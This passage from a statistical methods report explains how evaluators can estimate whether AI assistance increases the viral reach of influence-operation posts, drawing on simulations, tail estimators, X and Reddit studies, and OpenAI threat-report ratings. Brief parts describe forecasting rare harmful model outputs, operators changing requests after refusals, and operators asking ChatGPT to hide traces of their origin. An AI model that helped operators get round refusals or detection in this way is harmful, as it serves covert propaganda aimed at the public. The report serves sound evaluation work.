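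*POSIM* uses more real data. Its agents have explicit beliefs, emotions and motives, and in its statistical model, each burst of activity makes further activity more likely. Zhang and colleagues compared the simulation with three datasets of original posts, reposts and comments from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and report a close match on several statistical measures. They then used the simulation to test official responses to public anger, and found that empathetic messages could deepen negative feeling.

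A simulation that closely matches three public controversies provides useful evidence about how such events unfold. It can't establish how often an ordinary post becomes a large cascade, because that also depends on the many posts that never became controversies. Matching the frequency of large cascades is difficult even for a simulation built to do so. Goel and colleagues tuned theirs to Twitter data, and it still produced cascades of 100 accounts about four times too often.

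Before using a simulation to estimate uplift, an evaluator should run it without an influence operation and compare its exceedance rate and tail index with those of real posts from the same platform. These posts should not have been used to tune the simulation. If simulated posts pass the threshold four times too often, the estimated number of harmful posts will be about four times too high, even if the ratio between the arms is right.

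Simulations are already useful for testing a study design before running it. An evaluator can build a known effect into the simulation, such as a 29% rise in the exceedance rate, draw samples of the planned size, and see how often the planned analysis detects the effect. *POSIM* can also restart from a saved state under different interventions, which would show how much luck alone changes the outcome.

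### Adjusting for account size

Accounts' past records can make a live experiment more precise. Wang and Burke describe the use of data from before an experiment to reduce variance, a method often called CUPED. The evaluator records a measure X for each account before the study, such as its average log views over the previous three months. A regression on both arms gives the slope θ that best predicts the outcome Y from X. The evaluator then compares the arms using

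Y − θ(X − mean of X).

Adjusting the results for a measure X of each account's past record reduces the variance by r², the share that X explains. In Martin and colleagues' Twitter data, past records and basic account facts together explained 42% of the variance. With the same r², a study would need 42% fewer posts for the same precision. The method requires random assignment and a measure that AI has not already affected. It adds little to a paired experiment, because both arms use the same account.

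Adjustment helps much less with rare events. In the earlier example, where 1% of accounts produced all the large cascades, knowing exactly which accounts those were would explain only 2.5% of the variance in whether a post passed the threshold. Most posts from even the best accounts don't pass it, and no account record shows which ones will.

*Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests* (2025) combines this adjustment with trimmed means, because ordinary tests have low sensitivity when most values are zero and a few are very large. Trimming suits studies of typical engagement but not studies of influence operations, because it discards the viral posts.

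### Borrowing information about the tail

A better way to reduce noise without discarding viral posts is to learn the shape of the tail from a larger data set. Taddy, Lopes and Gardner (2016), in *Scalable semiparametric inference for the means of heavy-tailed distributions*, developed a method for doing this with customer spending on eBay. For posts, it would work as follows:

1. Choose a threshold u.
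2. Average the posts below u in the ordinary way.
3. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the posts above u. Start from a prior for ξ (which is 1/α) based on background data, and update it with the new posts.
4. Calculate the mean above the threshold from the fitted curve, which is u + σ/(1 − ξ).
5. Combine the two means according to the shares of posts below and above u.

Suppose 40 of 1,000 posts pass 1,000 views, and views above that threshold follow an exact Pareto distribution with an α of 1.4. The true mean of the posts above the threshold is then 3,500 views. If α is estimated from the 40 posts alone, its standard error is 0.22, and moving α by one standard error in either direction changes the mean to about 2,600 or 6,600 views. If α is estimated from 4,000 background posts above the threshold, moving it by one standard error changes the mean to only about 3,400 or 3,600.

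Taddy and colleagues tested their method on two groups of eBay users, each with more than ten million purchasers. They repeatedly drew 50,000 users, estimated average spending and compared the estimate with the average for the whole group. With a prior from background data, the method's typical error was 20% to 40% of the error from using the ordinary sample average, for most thresholds. The ordinary standard error was about a third of the true error, while the new method's standard error was close to correct. In two of four real experiments, the method changed whether an effect looked significant.

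The method assumes a finite mean, which is doubtful for social media data with α close to 1. It also assumes the chosen curve fits the data above the threshold u. To choose u, Taddy and colleagues look for the point where σ/(ξu) is close to 1 and rising.

The most important assumption for AI uplift is that the background data and the new data have similar tails. This was reasonable at eBay, because a small change to the website should hardly affect who makes a very large purchase, but AI might change the tail. Suppose AI lowers α from 1.4 to 1.3 and the evaluator has 40 AI-assisted posts above the threshold. With a prior as narrow as the tighter one Taddy and colleagues used, the estimate of α would move only about 2% of the way from 1.4 to 1.3. With a prior as wide as their other one, it would move about 14%, so the method would hide most of the effect in either case.

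Evaluators should use the background prior for the comparison arm, because it is well founded there, and report results for the AI arm both with and without it. If those two results differ greatly, there are too few data to show whether AI changes the tail.

### Estimating effects on posts larger than any in the sample

An evaluator may want to know how AI changes the size that only one post in 10,000 reaches, although the study has just 1,000 posts in each arm. The difference between the arms at such a rare size is an extremal quantile treatment effect. Deuber, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, estimate it in five steps:

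1. Estimate each post's chance of being AI-assisted from the characteristics of the post and account. In a randomised experiment, the researchers already know this chance.
2. Weight each post by one divided by the chance of the arm it ended up in. This makes the arms comparable.
3. In each arm, find the size that a moderately small share of posts reaches, such as 5%.
4. Apply the same weights in a Hill estimate of α from the posts above that size.
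5. Extend the tail to the rarer size and subtract one arm's result from the other's.

The formula for extending the tail is

q(p) ≈ q(τ) × (τ/p)^(1/α),

where q(p) is the size that a share p of posts reaches and τ is the larger share from step 3. Suppose α is 1.4 without AI and 1.3 with it, and every post has at least 100 views. One post in 20 then reaches about 850 views without AI and 1,000 with it. Going from one in 20 to one in 10,000 multiplies these sizes by 500^(1/1.4), or about 85, and by 500^(1/1.3), or about 119. The results are about 72,000 and 119,000 views, a difference of 47,000.

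This gives an answer where counting posts gives none, but the answer is very uncertain because, with 1,000 posts per arm, each estimate of α depends on only 50 posts. The ratio of the two sizes is 1.66, but its 95% interval would run from about 0.3 to 10, so an evaluator could not tell whether AI made the largest posts bigger or smaller.

The method assumes that one post's treatment does not affect another's reach, though such interference can occur. If posts are not randomised, it also assumes that the recorded characteristics capture everything that affects both AI use and reach, and that every kind of post could have been in either arm. The tail must approach a power law quickly enough, and the evaluator can't extrapolate it arbitrarily far. Deuber and colleagues compared three methods in simulations with 1,000 to 5,000 observations. This one usually had the smallest average squared error,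 and the coverage of its intervals was close to the target. But the simulated tails, with indices between 1.75 and 3, were lighter than those of most social media data.

The estimate also changes if someone adds the same number to every outcome, although the true difference between the arms does not. The Hill estimator uses ratios of sizes, and adding a constant changes those ratios. An influence operation could cause this by buying 500 fake views for every post. In the example with an α of 1.4, that would raise the Hill estimate from the top 5% of posts to about 1.85, making the tail look much lighter than it is. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) correct this problem in *A Location-Invariant Estimator of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*.

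The new method uses two thresholds. Let a be the share of posts above the lower one and b the share above the higher one. The evaluator subtracts the lower threshold, q(a), from the sizes before estimating α from the posts above q(b). The tail then follows

q(p) ≈ q(a) + [q(b) − q(a)] × [(a/p)^(1/α) − 1] / [(a/b)^(1/α) − 1].

An added constant remains in q(a) but cancels in the difference between arms, q(b) − q(a). The evaluator still needs the assumptions about randomisation, interference and the shape of the tail, and now has to estimate α from far fewer posts. At an α of 1.4, the conditions that Yu and colleagues set suggest using only about 60 of the largest 1,000 posts.

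The earlier version is therefore the better choice for most studies of reach, because views have a natural zero and few posts exceed the threshold. The newer version is a useful check if the evaluator suspects that every post received a similar number of fake views. It does not help if only one arm received them, because the constant would then not cancel.

### Forecasting rare model behaviour

AI developers also have to predict events too rare to appear in their tests. A model may behave safely in a thousand test conversations but fail somewhere in the billions that follow its release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) addresses this by measuring how close each test comes to a failure, not just whether it fails.

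"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" estimates, for each request to the model, the probability p that a response shows the unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Each p is converted into a score, −log(−log p). When the ten highest scores are plotted against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high, the points fall roughly on a straight line. Extending the line predicts the highest score, and therefore the highest p, in a much larger set of requests.

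Suppose the top 1% of requests each have at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the top 0.1% have at least a one-in-1,000 chance. The exponent has halved, from −6 to −3. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase in requests, the worst of 10,000 requests should have a chance of about 10^−1.5, or 3%, and the worst of 100,000 about 10^−0.75, or 18%. A test of 1,000 requests with one response each would probably not have shown the behaviour.

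When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast misuse among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of forecasts for the worst request were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Jones and colleagues tested increases of up to a thousandfold in the number of requests and assumed that later requests would resemble earlier ones.

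Evaluators of influence operations can borrow the use of a continuous measure. The number of views shows how close a post came to the threshold, which a yes-or-no count ignores. If the score is the logarithm of views, the fitted straight line is the Pareto tail on logarithmic axes, so fitting it is another way to estimate α. An evaluator should use more than ten posts, because with only ten, even a Hill estimate would have a standard error of about 0.44 at an α of 1.4.

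Researchers can send the same request to the same model hundreds of times, or calculate the probability of a response directly, but they can't publish the same post hundreds of times to an audience that has never seen it. A post's view count depends on the account's followers, the day's news and luck, as well as the quality of the text. The model determines only the text, so even a perfect forecast of its behaviour would not predict whether a post goes viral.

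Researchers could apply the method directly to the narrower question of how often a model will agree to write deceptive political posts when its safeguards usually prevent it. This forecast would help estimate how much usable text an operator could get, and therefore N. It would probably be too low if operators learned from refusals and changed their requests, which Jones and colleagues did not test.

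### Searching for a success or estimating an average

All of these methods try to measure an effect accurately, but an organisation that only wants to find something that works may need a different design. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) shows that when a few ideas are vastly better than the rest, many small tests can be better than a few large ones.

In their model, a company has many ideas, a limited number of users to test them on, and the option to discard ideas that fail. A small test can detect only very large effects. If the benefits of ideas have a heavy enough tail, with a tail index below 3, those large effects make up most of the total value, so small tests find most of it. An early draft, *A/B Testing* (2018), gives a simple derivation in which the value found by a small test of n users grows as n^((α−1)/2), where α is now the tail index of the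 benefits of ideas.

If the tail index α is 1.4, the value of a test grows as n^0.2, where n is its number of users. Splitting one test's users among ten ideas then yields 10 × (1/10)^0.2, or about 6.3 times as much value as testing one idea on all of them. If α is 4, the value grows as n^1.5, and the same split yields only about a third as much. The draft's data came from about 1,500 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing, where α was between 1 and 2. The average experiment had about 20 million users, and the draft concluded that Bing should test more ideas with fewer users each.

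This does not reduce the sample needed to estimate AI uplift. A search can ignore failures because the company does not adopt them, but an estimate of the average effect has to include them. The best result in a search also tends to be partly luck. Suppose researchers test 100 styles of post that are all equally good, and each test has a standard error of 20%. The best style will appear to be about 50% better than average. The researchers would have to test it again on new posts to find out whether the advantage is real.

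The model also assumes that test results follow a bell curve around the true value. That is reasonable for averages over millions of Bing users, but not for a handful of posts, where one lucky post can make a poor idea look excellent. An evaluator can still use many small tests to choose which AI models, languages or topics to study further, as long as they measure something like log views and follow up with a larger test on new posts.

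The difference between searching and averaging also affects how to interpret uplift. Suppose AI has no effect on 99 kinds of message but makes one kind five times as likely to pass the threshold. If an operation uses all 100 equally, its exceedance rate rises by only 4%. An operator who identified the successful kind and used only that would get a fivefold increase. A study that reported the 4% average would be accurate but would greatly understate what such an operator could achieve.

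Operators comparing kinds of messages would face the same shortage of viral posts as evaluators. If 1 in 4,000 posts goes viral, reliably detecting a fivefold increase in that rate takes about 14,500 posts of each kind. An operator may act on weaker evidence, but will then often choose a kind of message that did well only by chance.

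## Using platform data and threat reports

Published posts are far more plentiful than those an experiment could supply, and some come from real influence operations. Outsiders can study misleading posts that users have flagged on a platform, and AI companies' reports on operations they have banned. AI use was not randomly assigned in either case, so an evaluator has to ask how each post or operation got into the data.

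### AI-made misinformation on X

The largest samples come from Community Notes, a system in which X users write notes on posts they consider misleading and other users rate the notes. A note appears under the post only if people with differing views rate it helpful. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) covers 82,076 posts with helpful notes from January 2023 to January 2025. The researchers used a language model to read the notes and counted a post as AI-generated if any of its notes referred to AI-generated content, which gave 6,024 posts.

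| Measure | AI-generated posts compared with the rest | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions (views) | +40% | +12% |
| Likes | +48% | +19% |
| Reposts | +17% | +16% |

The adjustment controls for the account (such as its followers, age and verification), the content (such as topic, tone and whether it has a video) and the month. The AI-generated posts came from accounts with fewer followers, about 596,000 on average compared with 882,000, which should have reduced their reach. The drop from 40% to 12% therefore probably reflects differences in content. AI-generated posts more often had videos and were more often about entertainment, both of which were associated with more impressions.

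Whether to adjust for content depends on what the operator would have done without AI. About 87% of the AI-generated posts had an image or video, compared with 70% of the others. If an operator would otherwise have published plain text, the video is part of AI's contribution, and adjusting for it removes some of the effect. Adjusting for topic is easier to defend, because an operator usually chooses the topic first.

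Drolsbach and colleagues conclude that AI-generated misinformation is more likely to go viral, but their regressions compare average counts, not the share of posts above a threshold. If AI multiplied every post's impressions by 1.12 and the Pareto exponent α were 1.4, about 18% more posts would pass any high threshold. Confirming that gain at a base rate of 1 in 4,000 would take about 2.2 million posts per arm. The regressions also assume that very large counts are much rarer than under a Pareto distribution, so the reported p-values, all below 0.001, are probably too small.

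*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) compares viral posts with all posts in CONVEX, a dataset of over 150,000 pairs of notes and posts with misleading images or videos, up to January 2026. The paper sorts the posts into real media with a false caption, edited media and AI-generated media. It counts a post as viral if its combined retweets, likes and replies put it in the top 1% for its month. On average, the AI-generated share was 1.56 times as large among viral image posts as among all image posts, and 1.25 times as large for videos.

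These factors are not exceedance rate ratios, because they compare AI-generated posts with all posts, including the AI-generated ones. If V is the factor and s is AI's share of all posts, the exceedance rate ratio is

RR = V(1 − s) / (1 − Vs).

AI-generated images were 16.3% of the image posts, so the ratio is 1.56 × 0.837/(1 − 0.254), or about 1.75. For videos, with a share of 12.8%, it is about 1.30. Both figures are approximate because V is an average of monthly values while s covers the whole period. The ratio for images would be 1.6 if s were 5% and 2.1 if s were 30%. About 660 image posts fall in the top 1%. If posts were independent, the 95% interval from chance alone would be about 1.5 to 2.1 for images and 1.1 to 1.6 for videos.

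The ratio of 1.75 probably overstates how much more often AI-generated images spread widely, because likes dominate the score. The posts that Drolsbach and colleagues studied had about seven likes for every repost, and AI's lead was much larger in likes than in reposts. Chrysidis and colleagues also found that AI-generated posts attract likes more than retweets and replies. With an α of 1.4, 48% more likes would by itself produce a ratio of 1.73. The adjusted figure of 19% would produce 1.28, so the CONVEX ratio might also fall substantially after adjustment for accounts and content. The two studies use notes from the same system over overlapping periods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate datasets would be.

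### A mixed result from Reddit

*When GenAI Meets Fake News* (Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil, 2025) studied 5,660 posts from five Reddit communities, including r/conspiracy and r/politics. It grouped posts of the same image into 1,804 cascades and used classifiers to label misinformation and AI-generated images.

| Label | Mean score per post (upvotes) | Mean cascade size |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6,321 | 2.3 |
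| AI-generated only | 1,809 | 5.1 |
| Misinformation only | 35,567 | 2.6 |
| Both | 22,991 | 27.0 |

On Reddit, cascades of misinformation with AI were about ten times as large as those without it, but their posts scored 35% lower. This comparison is the closest to the X studies. The Reddit and X results both show that AI-generated misinformation gets reshared more, but they differ on its immediate popularity.

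The tenfold difference is weak evidence. One very large cascade could account for most of the average of 27. When a post named no source, the researchers linked it to the previous post of the same image, so people who found an image independently were counted as resharing it. The cascades with both labels lasted 577 days on average, which looks more like people reusing familiar images than a single wave of sharing.

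The labels are also uncertain. The AI classifier correctly labelled about 91% of 109 test images. If only 5% of the images on Reddit were AI-generated and the classifier was equally accurate on both kinds, about two-thirds of the images it labelled as AI-generated would be real.

### How flagging distorts the comparison

None of these figures is an estimate of uplift. On X, posts enter the data only after someone has noticed them, which can hide a real effect or create a false one. Suppose a post gets a note only once it has 10,000 views, α is 1.4, and AI gives every post 20% more views. AI then raises the number of posts that get a note by 29%. But among posts with notes, views follow the same distribution with or without AI, with a mean of 35,000, so a study comparing views among only those posts would find no difference.

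Now suppose that AI has no effect on reach, but people are slower to recognise AI-generated posts as misleading, so those posts get a note only once they reach 14,000 views. Their mean is then 49,000 views, 40% higher than for the other posts. This false effect is as large as the raw gap in impressions that Drolsbach and colleagues found.

In CONVEX, the first note did come later on AI-generated images, typically after 11.7 hours, compared with 9.4 hours for miscaptioned ones. But among videos with notes, raters reached agreement on 36% of AI-generated ones and 30% of miscaptioned ones. A study limited to posts with helpful notes could therefore include more AI-generated posts with smaller audiences, which would make AI look less effective. We can't tell from the published figures which distortion is larger.

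The flagged posts are also very different from the typical output of an influence operation. The 82,076 posts had more than 168 billion impressions, or about two million each, and averaged about 1,400 reposts. On Twitter in 2011–12, only one cascade in 100,000 reached 1,000 accounts. Many of the flagged posts are probably jokes or celebrity gossip, since 19% of the AI-generated ones were about entertainment, and the data don't show which posts came from influence operations.

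Imperfect labels are a smaller problem, at least if the errors are random. About 40% of the notes that Chrysidis and colleagues linked to AI-generated images did not explicitly mention AI. If Drolsbach and colleagues missed the same share, their 76,000 comparison posts include about 4,000 AI-generated ones. A true doubling of reach would then appear as a ratio of 1.9. The error could be larger if people mostly miss the most convincing fakes. They are also likely to miss AI-written text, which many operations produce.

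An evaluator can still use these results to plan a study. Exceedance rate ratios of 1.2 to 1.75 are reasonable values to try in a sample size calculation, but they should not go into a forecast of harm.

### Ratings of real operations

AI companies' threat reports are useful because they cover actual influence operations, but they have no comparison group. Medical researchers would call them a case series. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, from May 2024, was the first OpenAI report to rate several operations on the Breakout Scale, and it rated none of its five above Category Two. OpenAI added that the operations did not appear to have gained meaningfully larger audiences from its services. The low ratings support the view that these operations reached few people, but we can't tell from them how many people the operations would have reached without AI.

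The ratings can also change as evidence comes in. In *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), OpenAI put a Russian operation called Stop News in Category Three, mainly because a Welsh school, a Yorkshire church and other organisations seemed to have agreed to "information partnerships" with its fake news sites. Outside researchers later found that the operators had probably planted the partnership announcements by exploiting flaws in the organisations' websites. OpenAI lowered the rating to Category Two in the October edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

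The June edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) rates Sneer Review, a likely Chinese operation, as a low Category Three if its engagement was real. That was doubtful, because the operators had generated 220 comments for one of its TikTok videos, which showed 199.

The newest ratings are also low. OpenAI put a likely Chinese campaign about technology and tariffs in Category One (*PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, 2026). It put a campaign to promote a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute, at the lower end of Category Three (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). The table shows the latest ratings of 19 operations.

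| Category | Operations, with the date of the rating | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Five or Six | None | 0 |
| Four | Sponsored Discontent (February 2025); Trolling Stone, No Bell (February 2026) | 3 |
| Three | Sneer Review (June 2025); Fish Food (February 2026); International Burke Institute (August 2026) | 3 |
| Two | High Five, VAGue Focus, Helgoland Bite, Uncle Spam (June 2025); Stop News, Nine—emdash Line (October 2025) | 6 |
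| One | STORM-2035 (June 2025); Tech and Tariffs (June 2026) | 2 |
| Two or lower | Five operations (May 2024) | 5 |

All three operations in Category Four reached that category by placing articles on news websites, not through viral posts. Sponsored Discontent, which likely came from China, used ChatGPT to translate Chinese articles into Spanish and expand them, and newspapers in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador published them. At least one carried a "sponsored" label, so OpenAI suspects that the operators paid for some of the coverage. Trolling Stone defended an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina. Its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions, but OpenAI says regional news sites appear to have published some of its articles. No Bell placed articles on African news sites under the name of an academic who does not seem to exist.

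For these operations, the share of submitted articles that editors publish, with and without AI, is a better measure than views per post alone, which would have missed what made the operations successful. AI may raise that share by improving the articles' Spanish or English, but it may make no difference if the operator is paying for publication.

An operation in a low category can also have large view counts. High Five, run by a marketing company in the Philippines, posted TikTok videos that got from under 100 to over a million views. OpenAI still put it in Category Two, because dozens of fake accounts had commented on the videos and there was little sign that real people shared them.

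One case missing from the table shows how easily an evaluator could credit AI with a success it did not cause. In June 2024, an X account posted what looked like an error message from a Russian troll who had run out of ChatGPT credits. The account had earlier posted replies written by ChatGPT, but a person had apparently made up the error message. OpenAI rated this hoax at the upper end of Category Three. Anyone who classed all the account's posts as AI-assisted would have wrongly attributed its one success to AI. The original post had only five reposts and 14 quotes in one screenshot, but posts about it spread at least a thousand times further. Counting only the original post's reshares would therefore have missed nearly all of its audience.

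### What an absence of major successes can rule out

None of the 19 operations reached Category Five (amplification by a celebrity or prominent politician) or Category Six (an effect on policy). Even if the 19 were a random sample of AI-assisted operations, the share of such operations that reach those categories could be as high as about 15%, the exact 95% upper limit. With only the five operations from May 2024, the limit would be 45%.

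| True share of operations reaching Category Five or Six | Chance that none of 19 does |
|---|---|
| 1% | 83% |
| 5% | 38% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 15% | 5% |
| 20% | 1% |

Suppose that 5% of operations would reach these categories without AI and that AI doubles the share to 10%. The chance of seeing none among 19 operations would still be 14%, so the record is only weak evidence against a doubling. Ruling out a rate of 10% would take 29 operations without a major success, and ruling out 5% would take 59. The table covers 27 months, and at that pace collecting 59 operations would take about seven years. Detecting a doubling from 5% to 10% with 80% power would take more than 400 operations with AI and more than 400 without it.

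Three of the 19 operations are in Category Four, which is 16%, with a 95% interval of 3% to 40%. All three come from reports published in 2025 or later, but this is only weak evidence that AI-assisted operations are becoming more successful. OpenAI first reported seven of the 19 in 2024, and chance alone would put all three successes among the other 12 about 23% of the time.

These calculations treat the operations as independent, but some may not be. An account in the Tech and Tariffs campaign shared images that accounts in Nine—emdash Line had also used, although OpenAI does not consider this enough to connect the two. If several operations share staff and methods, the 19 cases amount to fewer than 19 independent ones, and the upper limits should be higher.

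### How detection shapes the record

Operations that investigators catch early have had less time to succeed. If an operation has a 1% chance of breaking out each week, it has an 8% chance of doing so in its first eight weeks and a 41% chance over a year. OpenAI thought the Sneer Review operation was in its infancy when the company banned the operation's accounts. Evaluators should therefore divide the number of breakouts by the total time the operations were active, rather than by the number of operations. Threat reports would need to give start dates to make this possible.

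A ban by an AI company also doesn't close an operation's social media accounts. A Philippine news site found that part of the Nine—emdash Line network was still active on X after its operators lost access to ChatGPT. A rating made at the time of a ban can therefore miss later success.

Each provider sees only its own users. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. By the end of the month, the user was asking it to polish a report on what appeared to be the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Other reports from the user mentioned Chinese models that the user's teams ran on their own computers.

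This is one of the few cases that show what an operator does when a provider withholds its model. The campaign attracted almost no audience. None of its YouTube videos got more than four views, and its most-viewed image on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, got 108. But nobody knows whether it would have reached more people with ChatGPT's help.

The same user claimed that their unit had published over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 had more than 300 shares or comments. Threat reports rarely give enough information to estimate an exceedance rate, but these figures imply one of just under 0.3%. On Twitter in 2011–12, about one cascade in 19,000 reached 300 accounts, so the unit's rate could be over 50 times as high. That is hard to believe for an operation whose visible posts mostly got no response. Its thousands of fake accounts may have supplied the shares and comments,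 and officials have a reason to exaggerate their results.

Combining reports from several providers would help, but it could count some operators twice. OpenAI linked an operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to the actor behind A2Z, a network OpenAI had banned the year before. Even a combined list would miss operators who use only downloaded models.

The most serious gap is undetected operations. Suppose 20% of all operations have a high impact. If investigators catch 10% of those and 50% of the rest, high-impact operations will make up only about 5% of published cases. If investigators instead catch 50% of the high-impact operations and 10% of the rest, the share will be about 56%. The first pattern is likely if skilled operators are better at both spreading content and hiding, and the second if popular operations attract more scrutiny. Threat reports don't show which pattern is closer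 to the truth.

Using AI may change an operation's chance of being detected. Operators have asked ChatGPT to leave out em-dashes and to hide signs that they are Russian, which could help them avoid notice. But using a monitored model also lets the provider see their work. OpenAI's investigation of the International Burke Institute started with AI-generated posts and led to a much larger operation. OpenAI's models had not written most of that operation's website content. The same operation might have gone unnoticed if it had not used AI.

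### The missing baseline and comparisons within one operation

To judge whether AI makes operations more successful, an evaluator also needs to know how often similar operations succeeded before generative AI. Lai and colleagues found no such baseline in their 2025 project for the Carnegie Endowment. Famous older cases such as Secondary Infektion, which reached Category Five without generative AI, can't provide one because people remember them partly for their success.

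A fairer baseline would include every operation that one platform removed during a fixed period before ChatGPT's release, whether or not it attracted attention. The same people should rate old and new operations by the same rules, after each has been active for the same length of time. Ben Nimmo devised the Breakout Scale and co-wrote OpenAI's 2025 reports, which probably helps consistency, but a second team should rate a sample of the cases independently.

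Comparing one operation before and after it adopts AI avoids differences in skill and resources between operators. The best example so far is Wack and colleagues' study of DC Weekly, a site whose output rose to about 2.4 times its earlier level after it adopted AI. The site, its purpose and probably its backers stayed the same, so AI is a plausible cause of the increase, but the budget or staff may have changed too.

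To apply this design to reach, an evaluator would need view counts for every article and would have to allow for the increase in volume. With 2.4 times as many articles and an α of 1.4, the largest hit in a period of the same length would typically be about 1.9 times as large (2.4^(1/1.4)), even if AI made no individual article more likely to spread. Comparing the site's biggest story before and after the switch would therefore confuse volume with quality. The evaluator could instead compare the share of articles above a fixed view threshold, which more volume alone would not be expected to change.

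The evaluator would also need data from similar sites that did not adopt AI, to account for other changes over the period. If views per article rose by 20% at the site that adopted AI and by 15% at the others, the estimated effect of AI would be an increase of about 4% (1.20/1.15).

Operators also change their methods after being exposed, which complicates comparisons over time. Stop News used many AI-generated images in 2024. After Meta and OpenAI reported on the operation, it used far fewer and moved towards videos with an AI-generated newsreader. Its YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, ranging from 126 to 37,000 views per video.

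These figures are useful because they cover all the channel's videos, not just those that someone flagged. But there is no matching set of videos with a human newsreader. Even with 50 videos of each kind and a standard deviation of 1 in the logarithm of views, the comparison would have 80% power only if AI changed typical reach by about 75%, and it would show almost nothing about how often videos go viral.

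The best observational study would combine records from an AI provider and a platform. The provider can identify text that its model wrote, and the platform has view counts for every post by the operation's accounts, including posts it later removed. An evaluator could then compare AI-assisted posts with other posts from the same accounts in the same weeks, without selecting posts for their popularity. This comparison is possible in principle because some accounts, such as those in Fish Food, seem to have posted both kinds.

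Bias could remain even then, because the operator decides which posts to write with AI. If people write the important posts and AI writes routine replies, AI will appear to reduce reach. Comparing posts of the same type, such as replies with replies, would remove some of this bias, but the evaluator still would not know why the operator chose AI for one post and a person for another.

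## Reporting the estimate and acting on it

With any study design, the result will often depend on a few exceedances. Suppose that 12,000 AI-assisted posts produce three cascades of at least 100 accounts. At the 2011–12 Twitter rate of one in 4,000, the evaluator would have expected three without AI, so the exceedance rate ratio is 1.0. The same data are compatible with a rate nearly three times the one expected without AI, so it would be misleading to report only that the study found no uplift.

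### What a report should contain

Readers can judge such a result for themselves if the report gives:

1. The estimand, including what the operators would have used instead of AI.
2. The main threshold, and evidence that the evaluator fixed it before seeing the results.
3. The number of posts, accounts and exceedances in each arm.
4. The full size curve for each arm, meaning the share of posts at or above every size.
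5. The main result with and without the largest post.
6. The largest uplift that the data do not rule out.

The number of accounts matters because three exceedances from one account may reflect a single lucky week. The size curve lets readers apply their own threshold. Suppose the three cascades in the example had 120, 180 and 450 accounts. The table uses the Twitter rates for larger cascades, and its last column gives the upper limit of the exact 95% interval.

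| Accounts in the cascade | Expected without AI | Observed with AI | Ratio | Largest ratio not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 3 | 3 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 300 or more | 0.63 | 1 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| 1,000 or more | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 31 |

The study provides the least evidence about the cascades that would do the most harm. An evaluator who reported only the last row's ratio of zero would make that evidence look the strongest.

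Recomputing the estimate without the largest post shows how much it depends on that post. In the earlier simulation of two identical arms with ten posts each, arm B's average was 2.2 times arm A's, but only 1.35 times without the largest post in each arm. Counts of exceedances are less sensitive to the largest post's size. Dropping the largest cascade from the 12,000 posts lowers the ratio of counts from 1.0 to 0.67, whether that cascade had 450 accounts or 450,000. The result with every post included should remain the main one, because the largest posts are the reason for doing the study.

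### The interval around three exceedances

The exact interval comes from the Poisson distribution. An evaluator would see three or fewer exceedances only 2.5% of the time if the true expected count were 8.77, and three or more only 2.5% of the time if it were 0.62. Dividing these two counts by the three exceedances expected without AI gives a 95% interval for the ratio of 0.2 to 2.9.

This treats the base rate as known, which is reasonable when it comes from hundreds of millions of cascades on the same platform. If the base rate came from a comparison arm of 12,000 posts that also had three exceedances, the interval would run from 0.13 to 7.5. A comparison arm ten times as large, with 30 exceedances, would narrow the interval to between 0.2 and 3.2.

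The study also had only a 26% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the rate of exceedances, because a statistically significant increase required at least eight.

### What a prior adds

An evaluator who has other evidence about the ratio can combine it with the data through a prior, a probability distribution for the ratio before the study. A gamma distribution is convenient because the combined estimate is then

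(rw + x) / (w + E).

Here r is the prior's average value for the ratio, x is the number of exceedances observed, and E is the number expected without AI. The weight w is measured in expected exceedances, so a prior with a w of 10 counts as much as an earlier study in which the evaluator expected 10 exceedances without AI and observed 10r with AI.

| Prior | 95% interval before the study | 95% interval after it | Chance that AI at least doubles the rate |
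|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1, w = 1 | 0.03 to 3.7 | 0.3 to 2.2 | 4% |
| r = 1, w = 10 | 0.5 to 1.7 | 0.5 to 1.6 | 0.2% |
| r = 1.5, w = 10 | 0.8 to 2.3 | 0.8 to 2.1 | 4% |
| r = 3, w = 10 | 2.0 to 4.2 | 1.7 to 3.5 | 90% |

With a w of 10, an analyst who starts at 1 and another who starts at 3 get intervals that do not overlap, although both have seen the same three exceedances. The study supplies 3/13, or 23%, of the weight in their estimates. A study ten times as large, with 30 exceedances against 30 expected, would supply 75%, and the two intervals would overlap, at 0.7 to 1.3 and 1.1 to 1.9.

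Even a modest prior can determine the conclusion. With an r of 1 and a w of 3, the top of the interval falls to 1.9, so the analyst could report that the data rule out a doubling, even though half of the evidence would be the analyst's own assumption.

A prior is still worth using if it is based on data. The comparisons of flagged posts on X suggest ratios between about 1.2 and 1.75, but those posts differ so much from ordinary ones that a prior based on them should be wide. The evaluator should set the prior before the study, also report the interval without it, and show the result under a prior a critic would choose.

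### Testing against a maximum tolerable uplift

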